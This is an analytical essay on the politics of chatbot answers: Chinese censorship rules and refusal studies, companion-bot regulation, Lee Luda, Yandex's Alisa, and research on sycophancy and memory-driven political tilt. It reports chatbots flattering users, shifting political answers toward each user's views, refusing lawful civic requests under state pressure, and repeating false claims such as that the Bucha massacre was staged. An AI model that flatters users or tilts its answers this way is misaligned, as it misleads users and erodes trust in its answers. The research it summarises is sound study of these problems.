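China began regulating what chatbots write on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. The measures require chatbots to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. They also ban content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. A company whose chatbot could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. CEIAS, a research institute, counts 611 services and 306 apps registered by November 2025.

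Officials also test the models by asking them questions. Woo, in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the test has 2,000 questions and that specialised agencies now help companies pass it. The topics include President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times. To prepare, companies filter their training data and keep lists of sensitive keywords, which they are supposed to update weekly. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes someone at a company that failed its first attempt, who described "a bit of guessing and adjusting" over several months.

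A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out some of the thresholds. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) bars companies from training on any source if more than 5 per cent of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 kinds of risk. Companies may find this hard to achieve on political subjects. When Fudan University put difficult questions about the core values to several chatbots, the best of them, ByteDance's Doubao, gave compliant answers only 66.4 per cent of the time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*

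The regulator also discourages companies from refusing every political question, which would be the easiest way to comply. The Asia Business Daily reports that a chatbot must refuse fewer than 5 per cent of the questions during the official test. Under the standard, companies should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that invite unlawful content, and answer everything else. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a chatbot passes if it refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of banned questions and at most 5 per cent of a sample of legitimate ones. A Chinese company therefore has to teach its chatbot to write an acceptable answer about Xi's achievements, and a calm, well-organised summary works well.

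Except on forbidden subjects, the standard describes much the same assistant as an American behaviour specification does. Answers should address what the user meant and agree with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The people who write and rate ordinary training examples should aim for accuracy, objectivity and diversity. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the document, so it may partly record what Chinese companies were already doing.

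### What Chinese models won't answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question 100 times. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media. In Chinese, the refusal rates were 60 per cent for BaiChuan, about 36 for DeepSeek, 32 for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10 for ChatGLM. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

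Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But two Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, made such errors only about 8 per cent of the time, so error rates distinguish Chinese models from American ones much less clearly than refusal rates do.

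ChatGLM withheld facts using a standard refusal that was worded like a statement of neutrality: "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". An American chatbot might use almost the same sentence to decline to pick a presidential candidate, and then still describe both candidates' policies.

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text or weaker technology could explain the refusals. Both should affect all political questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive ones. Switching from Chinese to English also made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. ChatGLM, which refused least often among the Chinese models, predates the 2023 rules. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove causation.

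A later experiment locates the limits more exactly. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese and four American models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and the American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

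| Setting of the request | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi offered "a practical framework" for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the location to Chinese cities, Kimi declined and referred the user to official channels. A worker in Shanghai who wanted to petition for a higher minimum wage would presumably get less help from Kimi than one in Toronto, even if both could get a balanced summary of the economics.

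Liu and colleagues also found that the Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests even when the aim was to mobilise the government's supporters. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were stricter than those censors, since they also refused 42 per cent of requests simply to criticise the government. Most of them could distinguish criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests, so confusion doesn't explain the broad refusals.

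These requests were in English. When asked in Chinese, the models refused outright less often but deflected more, by hedging heavily or referring the user to an official body. Deflections made up 23 per cent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models seem more forthcoming in Chinese than they are.

American models were also more cautious about China. Liu and colleagues made a wider comparison, between harmful political requests and equally harmful non-political ones, which weakens any claim that Chinese models are especially cautious about politics in general. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider on the political requests, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The contrast between settings is much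 firmer evidence because each model was compared with itself.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how readily nineteen models would work with 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political material. Claude Opus 5 complied 83 per cent of the time when given these claims, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary political ones.

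### China's companions

XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, was very popular in China eight years before ChatGPT, and newer apps such as MiniMax's Xingye and ByteDance's Maoxiang let people chat with invented characters. The government has decided to regulate companion chatbots rather than ban them. The internet regulator published draft rules on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes them as a response to concern about "AI companion addiction". Five government departments issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

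The final rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties:

- Companies must not pander to users to the point of making them emotionally dependent, or design a service to replace their social lives.
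- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to offer other such services to children under 14.
- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must submit a safety assessment before launch, and another on reaching a million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

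Fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $30,000), which is little for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop offering the service. The core socialist values also apply here, so companion chatbots such as virtual girlfriends have to be politically acceptable.

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any product that imitated human personality and interacted emotionally with people, and did not exempt assistants. The final version exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. California's law on companion chatbots has a similar exemption. Two governments with very different politics have thus given companies the same reason to keep a general assistant businesslike.

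China sees uses for emotional chatbots as well as dangers. The final text of its rules, available in Japanese translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), encourages companies to develop them for looking after children and keeping elderly people company.

### Luda and Rinna

Lee Luda, a chatbot from the Seoul company Scatter Lab, had the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020, and more than 750,000 people used it within about three weeks. The Korea Times (2021) reports that over 80 per cent of them were teenagers. People liked its spontaneous and natural reactions, according to AFP's *S. Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (The Star, 2021).

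Luda got that spontaneity from private messages. Scatter Lab had collected conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, through two other apps it ran, Science of Love and Text At. Verdict reports that it gathered 9.4 billion conversations by 600,000 people, who had not agreed to this use. The first Luda also chose its replies from a store of real messages, so it could repeat what someone had written to a friend or lover.

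Two problems led Scatter Lab to suspend Luda. The chatbot insulted gay and disabled people, and some men steered it into sexual conversations. Then users of the other apps found out where its way of talking had come from. Scatter Lab announced the suspension on 11 January 2021, 19 days after launch, according to DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture*. The company promised to destroy the database and the trained model. In April the privacy regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, as Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports. The data included messages from 200,000 children under 14.

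Scatter Lab kept the character, which neither complaint required it to give up. On 27 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, it relaunched Luda on its own platform. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* explains that the new version wrote its own sentences and had extra training in how to build a close relationship. Scatter Lab had concluded that its data and safeguards were at fault, and it made the character more intimate.

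Microsoft had shown earlier that such a character could last in Japan. In 2015 it launched Rinna, a teenage schoolgirl character who chatted, joked and played word games with millions of people on the messaging service LINE. Microsoft moved the business into a separate Japanese company in 2020. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot with a similar age and sex, lasted less than a day in the United States. The way people interacted with the two chatbots explains the difference better than national taste does. Tay learned from hostile strangers in public, while Rinna mostly talked in private with people who had chosen to add it as a contact.

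Both companion chatbots and neutral assistants have attracted users in East Asia and the United States. Replika, an American companion app, found a large audience in much the same way as Luda and Rinna, and Luda's first users were mostly teenagers, who were also drawn to Character.AI. OpenAI said in 2025 that Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any other country except the United States. Luda and Rinna are good evidence that a market for companions existed independently of ChatGPT, since both came before it. But neither was a general assistant, so they aren't evidence that Korea or Japan would have chosen a different default.

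### Alisa

Alisa comes closer to an alternative default because it was a general assistant from the start. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, launched it in October 2017 and gave it a deliberately sharp-tongued persona. When a user said "I feel sad," it could reply, "No one said life was about having fun."

Alisa's sharpness extended to politics. East-West Digital News' *After praising stalinism, Yandex’s AI assistant takes on Putin* reports that it also told people to oppose gay marriage and put up with domestic violence. When someone asked why Putin lies, it replied that "he knows no other way". These answers fit no single political camp, which suggests that Yandex had too little control over them rather than an agenda. Yandex conceded that Alisa had offended users in a few cases and said it was training the assistant to be "supportive and polite", which is roughly how OpenAI describes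 its assistant.

Alisa then began avoiding political questions. When Thomas Kent of Columbia University asked it whether Russia is a democracy, it answered, "I don't understand this topic," according to Straight Arrow News' *‘Alice,’ Russia’s AI, says ‘better keep quiet’ on Putin, political questions*. The report estimates that Alisa had 66 million monthly users.

Russian officials objected when chatbots avoided political questions. In May 2024 the former president Dmitry Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" (The Moscow Times, 2024). Later that month Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential human rights council, complained that neither Alisa nor a rival assistant would say who owned the Donbas or what had happened in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. He noted that ChatGPT did answer, giving each side's opinion in turn. Alexander Kraynov,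 Yandex's director of AI development, said that a wrong answer would probably get the product banned. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) also quotes Igor Ashmanov, another council member, who objected to giving children several points of view and said that "a child should have only one answer."

By early 2026 Alisa often gave that one answer. The research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, about seven well-documented facts of the war (Euronews, 2026). Respublica reports that two people scored the 126 answers. In Russian, Alisa supported the Kremlin's version in six of its seven answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged. In English, it refused six of the seven questions, according to an article in The Kyiv Independent by the study's author. The researchers also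 filmed it giving an accurate answer about Bucha, which was then replaced by a refusal. Evidently the underlying model could give the facts, and another part of the product blocked them.

The test was very small, with seven questions each asked once per language, and the questions came from known Russian propaganda, where Alisa was likely to do badly. Even so, Alisa's Russian answers were close to what Ashmanov had wanted. It is unclear whether Yandex changed them because of such criticism, but a company that fears a ban has a strong reason to respond to it.

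### Humain Chat

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain Chat in August 2025. The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025) quotes the company describing its model as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage". Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model. Humain asked its evaluators to check for cultural authenticity and Islamic values, whereas OpenAI had asked InstructGPT's raters to imagine a customer assistant.

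That process could produce a distinct persona or only a familiar assistant with better knowledge of Arabic and Islam. Outside tests of the chatbot have focused on how well it handles Arabic and its dialects, so the claim about values rests mainly on Humain's own account. A more useful test would be to ask the chatbot about matters on which Muslims disagree, such as charging interest on a mortgage, and check whether it sets out the views of the different schools of law or gives a single ruling. Setting out those views would be even-handed within Islam, even if the chatbot took the authority of Islamic law for granted.

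### A shared manner or an American norm

General assistants everywhere may have the same manner and differ only on forbidden or official subjects. The trait scores of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi support this, though Qwen's preference for assistant-like traits is mild. So does Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese and American models behave much more alike on less sensitive questions. Yandex also chose to make its originally sarcastic assistant more polite. But the resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because some Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers, which may have given those models Claude's manner.

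On another reading, neutrality is a local norm that American companies export with their products. The clearest evidence is Ashmanov's remark, because he had heard how ChatGPT presents both sides and rejected the principle. China's rules similarly treat some questions as closed. An earlier comparison of base models with finished ones also found that post-training usually moved answers on geopolitics towards the developer's region. But Ashmanov advises a president and the Chinese regulator serves a ruling party, so their demands are evidence of what those states want from a chatbot, and very little evidence of what a user in Kazan or Chengdu would prefer.

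Asking one model the same questions in several languages helps to separate the two readings, because the company and its rules stay the same. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then compared pairs of answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

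The researchers found the same pattern elsewhere when they tested GPT and Claude models in the languages of 37 countries, using languages with at least 70 per cent of their speakers in one country. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. Training text is the likely cause. In a large public collection of Chinese web pages, Waight and colleagues found wording from state-coordinated news in 1.64 per cent of the documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained an open model on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the government than before in almost 80 per cent of comparisons.

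An American company can therefore have one rule about objectivity worldwide while its chatbot unintentionally gives different political answers in different languages. The language can also affect how often a model refuses to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about politicians very often in Russian, and that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of those refusals happened only because the model didn't recognise the politician.

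These experiments measured opinions and refusals, not tone, but their results fit the idea of a shared manner better than that of separate national personas. A calm, structured answer can present Beijing's or Moscow's position as easily as a balanced one. Chatbots differ most in the list of questions they treat as settled. OpenAI also has such a list, which includes the wrongness of slavery, and the American government has begun to press its suppliers about theirs. The important differences are who draws up the list and whether its answers are true. It is reasonable to treat the wrongness of slavery as settled, but a chatbot that calls the Bucha massacre staged is saying something false.

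None of this settles whether people outside the United States like hearing both sides of an argument. The survey in which both political camps approved of balanced answers included only Americans. Repeating it in Korea or Saudi Arabia, on issues that divide people there, would test the idea of a local norm far more directly than statements by regulators or council members.

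## Whether neutrality survives competition

No American law requires OpenAI or Google to keep a neutral default for the general public, though governments limit some of what chatbots may write. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, one company could win customers by offering one, and its rivals might have to follow. Economists have studied the same danger in newspapers. Competition reduces slant in one influential model and increases it in another.

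### Two models of slanted news

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike blatant distortion. The newspapers in their model slant stories only by choosing which facts to print. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, one newspaper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote an economist who blames the government. Another can report a rise of only 0.2 percentage points and quote a strategist who recommends buying shares.

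When all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant towards it exactly as far as a single one would, and competition only lowers the price. When readers disagree, a single newspaper slants towards the middle because it wants everyone to buy, as long as their views are not too far apart, but two competing newspapers slant towards opposite sides.

The standard version of this problem spreads readers evenly along a line from 0 to 1. On the minimum wage, 0 could stand for abolishing it and 1 for doubling it. One paper slants towards a point a, and the other towards a point b further right. A reader at x who buys the first paper bears its price, p₁, plus a cost t(x − a)² that grows with the square of the distance, where t measures how much readers mind the mismatch. A reader is indifferent between the papers if

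p₁ + t(x − a)² = p₂ + t(x − b)².

Everyone to the left of that reader buys the first paper. The papers choose their positions first and their prices afterwards. If printing costs nothing and each paper sets its best price given the other's, the first paper sells to a share (2 + a + b)/6 of readers at a price of t(b − a)(2 + a + b)/3. It earns

profit₁ = t(b − a)(2 + a + b)² / 18.

Lowering a shrinks the last factor, because the paper loses readers in the middle to its rival. It also widens the gap b − a, which lets both papers charge more because fewer readers will switch to save a little money. The first paper's profit peaks where b = 2 + 3a. The second paper's problem is symmetric, so b = 1 − a, and the two conditions together give a = −1/4 and b = 5/4.

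| Positions of the two papers | Price of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.5t | 0.25t |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0t | 0.5t |
| −1/4 and 5/4 | 1.5t | 0.75t |

Both papers end up beyond the ends of the line, each more partisan than its most partisan reader. Both would earn more if they moved further out together, but neither gains by moving alone. If the first paper moved out to −1/2 or in to 0, its profit would fall from 0.75t to roughly 0.735t. The split benefits few readers, because only those in the outermost eighth at each end get a paper closer to their own view than a single seller's paper at 1/2 would be.

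The result depends on price competition, but most people use chatbots for free. When prices are fixed at zero, a company that moves away from its rival's political position loses users and can't make up for it by charging more, so two free chatbots would both stay near the middle. On this account, an openly partisan chatbot is more likely to come from a company that charges for it than from one that gives it away.

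Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reached a more hopeful conclusion in their 2006 paper *Media Bias and Reputation*. In their model, readers want only the truth but can't tell directly whether a newspaper is reliable, so they trust it more when its reports match what they already think. Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure that a higher minimum wage led to job losses in her city, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be reliable (always right) or careless (right half the time). Her confidence that it is reliable rises from 50 to 62 per cent if it reports job losses and falls to 29 per cent if it reports none. A newspaper that knows there were no losses can therefore protect its reputation by reporting some.

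The calculation changes if she may later learn the truth. A paper she catches in a falsehood loses all its credibility with her, while the credibility of one that correctly reported the unwelcome fact rises to 67 per cent. If she doesn't suspect deliberate slant, a paper does better by reporting honestly once her chance of learning the truth exceeds about one in three. Competition raises that chance, and so reduces slant in this model, because one paper's report can expose another's error.

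The two models together suggest that competition protects accuracy on facts better than neutrality on values. People can eventually learn how many restaurants closed after a wage rise, but no later event will show whether better pay for some workers was worth the jobs that others lost.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) provides a rough test. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed randomly assigned views over seven messages, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored any position the system took on a scale from 0 to 10. On climate change, four systems gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers that differed by less than 0.2 points on average. On abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users, close to "legal in all cases", and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. All six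 systems shifted toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

Two results fit this explanation less well. Grok scored 9.64 on climate change when it had no information about the user but only 6.78 with strong sceptics, even though anyone can look up the facts. Every system also condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it, although no measurement can settle a moral question. Mullainathan and Shleifer's case of shared beliefs explains the second result better than checking does, since almost all of a company's customers agree about Nazism. That protection depends on the consensus being right, because sellers in the model slant towards a shared belief whether or not it is true.

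### A separate answer for each user

Mullainathan and Shleifer briefly consider a single owner with two papers, who would slant each toward a different group of readers but make neither more extreme than the most extreme readers. On the line from 0 to 1, that owner would place the papers at 1/4 and 3/4, so no reader would be more than 1/4 from the nearest one. Four papers would cut that maximum distance to 1/8. Another edition soon costs a newspaper owner more than it earns, but a chatbot already writes a new answer for every user, so the distance could fall to zero without the company taking a public position.

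Competition would not necessarily prevent this. Someone who gets individual answers is an audience with a single belief, so in the model, two companies competing for her would both slant their answers towards what she thinks.

Reputation also becomes a weaker check. A reader can compare two newspapers because every reader of a given paper gets the same text. If two chatbots have each learned that a user opposes the minimum wage, she may hear the same slant from both and take it as confirmation. Timoneda points out that unequal treatment of users is visible only when conversations are compared, so someone who receives a balanced answer cannot know that another person received a partisan one.

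All this assumes that a company would gain from agreeing with its users about politics. The gain would depend on how much users mind hearing the other side.

### What balance costs in approval

The survey by Stray and colleagues is the largest direct measurement of that disadvantage. It tests a definition of neutrality called maximum equal approval, which Stray had proposed a year earlier in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). In that version, an answer was neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly included their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray presented it as a numerical form of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. He rejected the simpler rule that AI should never change anyone's mind, because a system trained to follow it would have to hide good arguments or even lie.

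The survey applied this by choosing the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest gap between the sides. An answer is on the frontier if no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, so an answer that both sides dislike equally doesn't qualify. Grok's default answers scored nearly evenly, averaging 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals, but the survey's balanced answers scored higher with both. Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue in twenty.

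The researchers chose 20 issues where opinions depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and used one survey question per issue to define the two sides. For each issue they took ten Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and lightly edited them into prompts. Each prompt got eight answers. Five were the default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

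The 7,434 American participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. Conservatives and liberals each rated it about 0.06 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an answer that took their own side, a drop of less than 10 per cent. Their agreement that the answer was fair dropped by at most 2 per cent. People apparently recognise a fair answer even when they would have slightly preferred a partisan one.

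Approval fell sharply among some groups, which the average doesn't show. A balanced answer on abortion lowered conservatives' approval by 26 per cent, and one on moving money from the police to social services lowered liberals' approval by 14 per cent. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Emotionally or politically charged prompts also lowered approval, so the people who ask most angrily may be the hardest to satisfy with balance.

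A balanced answer gets higher average approval from a pool of raters than a partisan one until about 78 per cent of the raters share a side. The same threshold applies to how certain a chatbot must be of one user's politics before siding with that user gets more approval than balance. A chatbot that knows nothing about a user would therefore get more approval with balanced answers on most issues. On abortion, it could side with a user it believed to be conservative at a lower level of certainty, because agreement raises conservatives' approval so much more.

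The survey measured approval of single answers, whereas competition depends on how people choose between products. Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the model and would use it again, and the replies closely tracked approval. But the participants read answers to other people's questions and never saw an agreeing answer beside a balanced one. Even if a deficit of 0.06 doesn't matter to people considering only one app, it may determine which app they choose when they compare two.

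### What people choose

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots about a personal situation. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial and offered several perspectives, and one challenged the user. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected from random choice. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

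The appeal of an agreeing chatbot also lasted. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned to a chatbot talked to it every other day. People with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral one, and the difference grew, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory might have strengthened the effect.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read an answer to somebody else's dilemma, and in the other they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. In both, people who got sycophantic answers rated them about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right. Cheng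 and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery.

These results are closer to PARETO's than they first appear, since agreement raised approval by about 9 per cent in the political survey too. The studies differ more on how the preference would affect a market than on its size. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a modest preference can determine what most users choose when the alternatives are easy to reach.

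Other evidence suggests that more flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, an "objective" one, or one of two that were mildly or strongly sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average trust and satisfaction of the four. The objective one scored lower than the ordinary one for trust (3.73 against 4.26), satisfaction and respect. On these results, a company would have lost approval by making its chatbot more austere and gained little by making it more flattering.

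Some people also stop believing a chatbot once they notice that it agrees with everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." Only about 1.3 per cent of the discussions in the study raised this problem, though users can complain only about flattery they notice. Other users welcomed the validation and said it helped their mental health.

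The experiments by Cheng and Ibrahim concern personal troubles. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may want something different when she asks about tariffs. PARETO's participants often praised balanced answers for being impartial, even when they disagreed with a view the answer included. People may therefore accept a chatbot that is balanced about politics, even if they would stop using one that was equally balanced about their marriage. If so, companies could make their assistants more agreeable and still keep them neutral on politics, as long as training for one doesn't affect the other.

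### Memory and political tilt

A chatbot can drift towards its users' politics without its company deciding to abandon neutrality. ChatGPT remembers details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, mostly so that people don't have to repeat themselves. Those details often reveal a person's politics, and a model that human raters have rewarded for agreement may adjust its answers to match.

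Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave GPT-4o three personas. The conservative persona opposed abortion and diversity programmes, favoured gun rights over gun control and worried about vaccines. The liberal persona took the opposite positions, and the third expressed no views. The researchers supplied the views either through ChatGPT's custom instructions or by getting it to store them as memories, and never mentioned a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the conservative persona used the words "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the liberal persona used "democracy" and "global" more often.

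ChatGPT's answers to the persona without views were most like its answers to the liberal persona with custom instructions, which is consistent with other evidence that ChatGPT leaned left. With only three personas and eight questions, however, some of the differences could be due to chance. Creating the memories was also laborious. ChatGPT stored nothing when the statements were repeated ten times, and it recorded the liberal persona's view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion.

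CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a more realistic test by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last four days before the November midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races put political questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, including whatever information it had stored about them. They asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so that the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI judges then rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

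Turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The tilt seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. According to an earlier summary quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), answers with memory were also 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The results are preliminary.

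A shift this small would hardly change anyone's vote, and a reader could not detect it in a single answer. But it is the pattern the economic argument predicts, and it appears in an app whose maker tells its models not to assume that users want a particular perspective. The tilt could also grow as memories accumulate, although a single study cannot show whether it is growing.

Timoneda found much larger shifts, including 3.6 points out of 10 for GPT-5.5 on abortion. Users in that study had just spent several messages arguing about abortion before demanding a direct answer. The Princeton participants' saved memories were mostly about everyday matters, and the questions were about candidates and tariffs. Timoneda also used GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, which leaves out the ChatGPT app's instructions. The two studies probably show the ends of a range, with answers shifting slightly when a chatbot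 has only background knowledge of someone and strongly when the person has just argued a case.

Political adaptation can also change which users get an opinion. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if the model sets out both sides without endorsing one, so a high refusal rate here mostly means that the model stayed neutral. Gemma, Google's open model, took no position in any of its 900 answers on abortion. Claude took one in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the conservatives got a liberal opinion and some a conservative one, so Claude was not simply flattering them. Anthropic's test of even-handedness would miss this difference between users because it varies the request and not the person asking, and the similar tests that federal buyers may ask for would miss it too.

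Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are also tracking how election answers vary between users. They told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

### Several voices instead of one

Some researchers would deliberately give up the single neutral voice. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues argue that one fluent, finished answer discourages people from thinking a question through, passes on the model's political leanings unnoticed, and flattens differences between cultures. They propose showing several personas with different perspectives at once, either side by side or behind controls that let the user show and hide them. One model could write all of them, for example by answering the minimum-wage question as a union organiser, a restaurant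 owner and a labour economist, and leave the user to compare the answers.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspaper model, a conscientious reader buys both partisan papers. Each paper prints the facts that the other leaves out, so she ends up as well informed as a reader of an unslanted paper. Few people buy two newspapers, but a chatbot could show everyone both accounts on one screen.

Showing opposing personas side by side helps only people who read both. If users can hide a persona, many will probably hide the one that annoys them and will then have chosen a partisan chatbot. The company also has to choose which personas to include. A panel of an organiser, an owner and an economist leaves out the teenager who can't find a first job, and if the company adds her, it still has to decide who else is missing. Single-voice assistants have the same problem with which arguments to include, but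 a panel at least makes the choice visible.

PARETO's balanced answer was close to this design, with one paragraph from each side, and both sides approved of it. It is not known whether named characters would improve on plain paragraphs. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated measures or expert judgments, with little evidence from ordinary users. They also cite work in which models drifted noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight turns, so a panel's characters might become harder to tell apart during a long conversation. ChatGPT's existing presets don't test the idea, since they change its manner and show one voice at a time.

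Stray and colleagues accept that some AI systems should argue for a cause, but they prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that are each trusted by a different side. They might accept a panel inside a single product, but they would not accept a market of rival partisan chatbots.

### How erosion would show

The usual measurements could miss the change. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok on abortion. Among answers that took a position, those Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 in February 2026, while those Grok 4.3 gave them by July were below 5. Yet if neutral answers count as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. The average would also stay the same if a chatbot moved left for liberals and equally far right for conservatives. Tracking how the same system treats different users over several years would provide better evidence.

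| What to watch | Latest reading | Measured by | What would show erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
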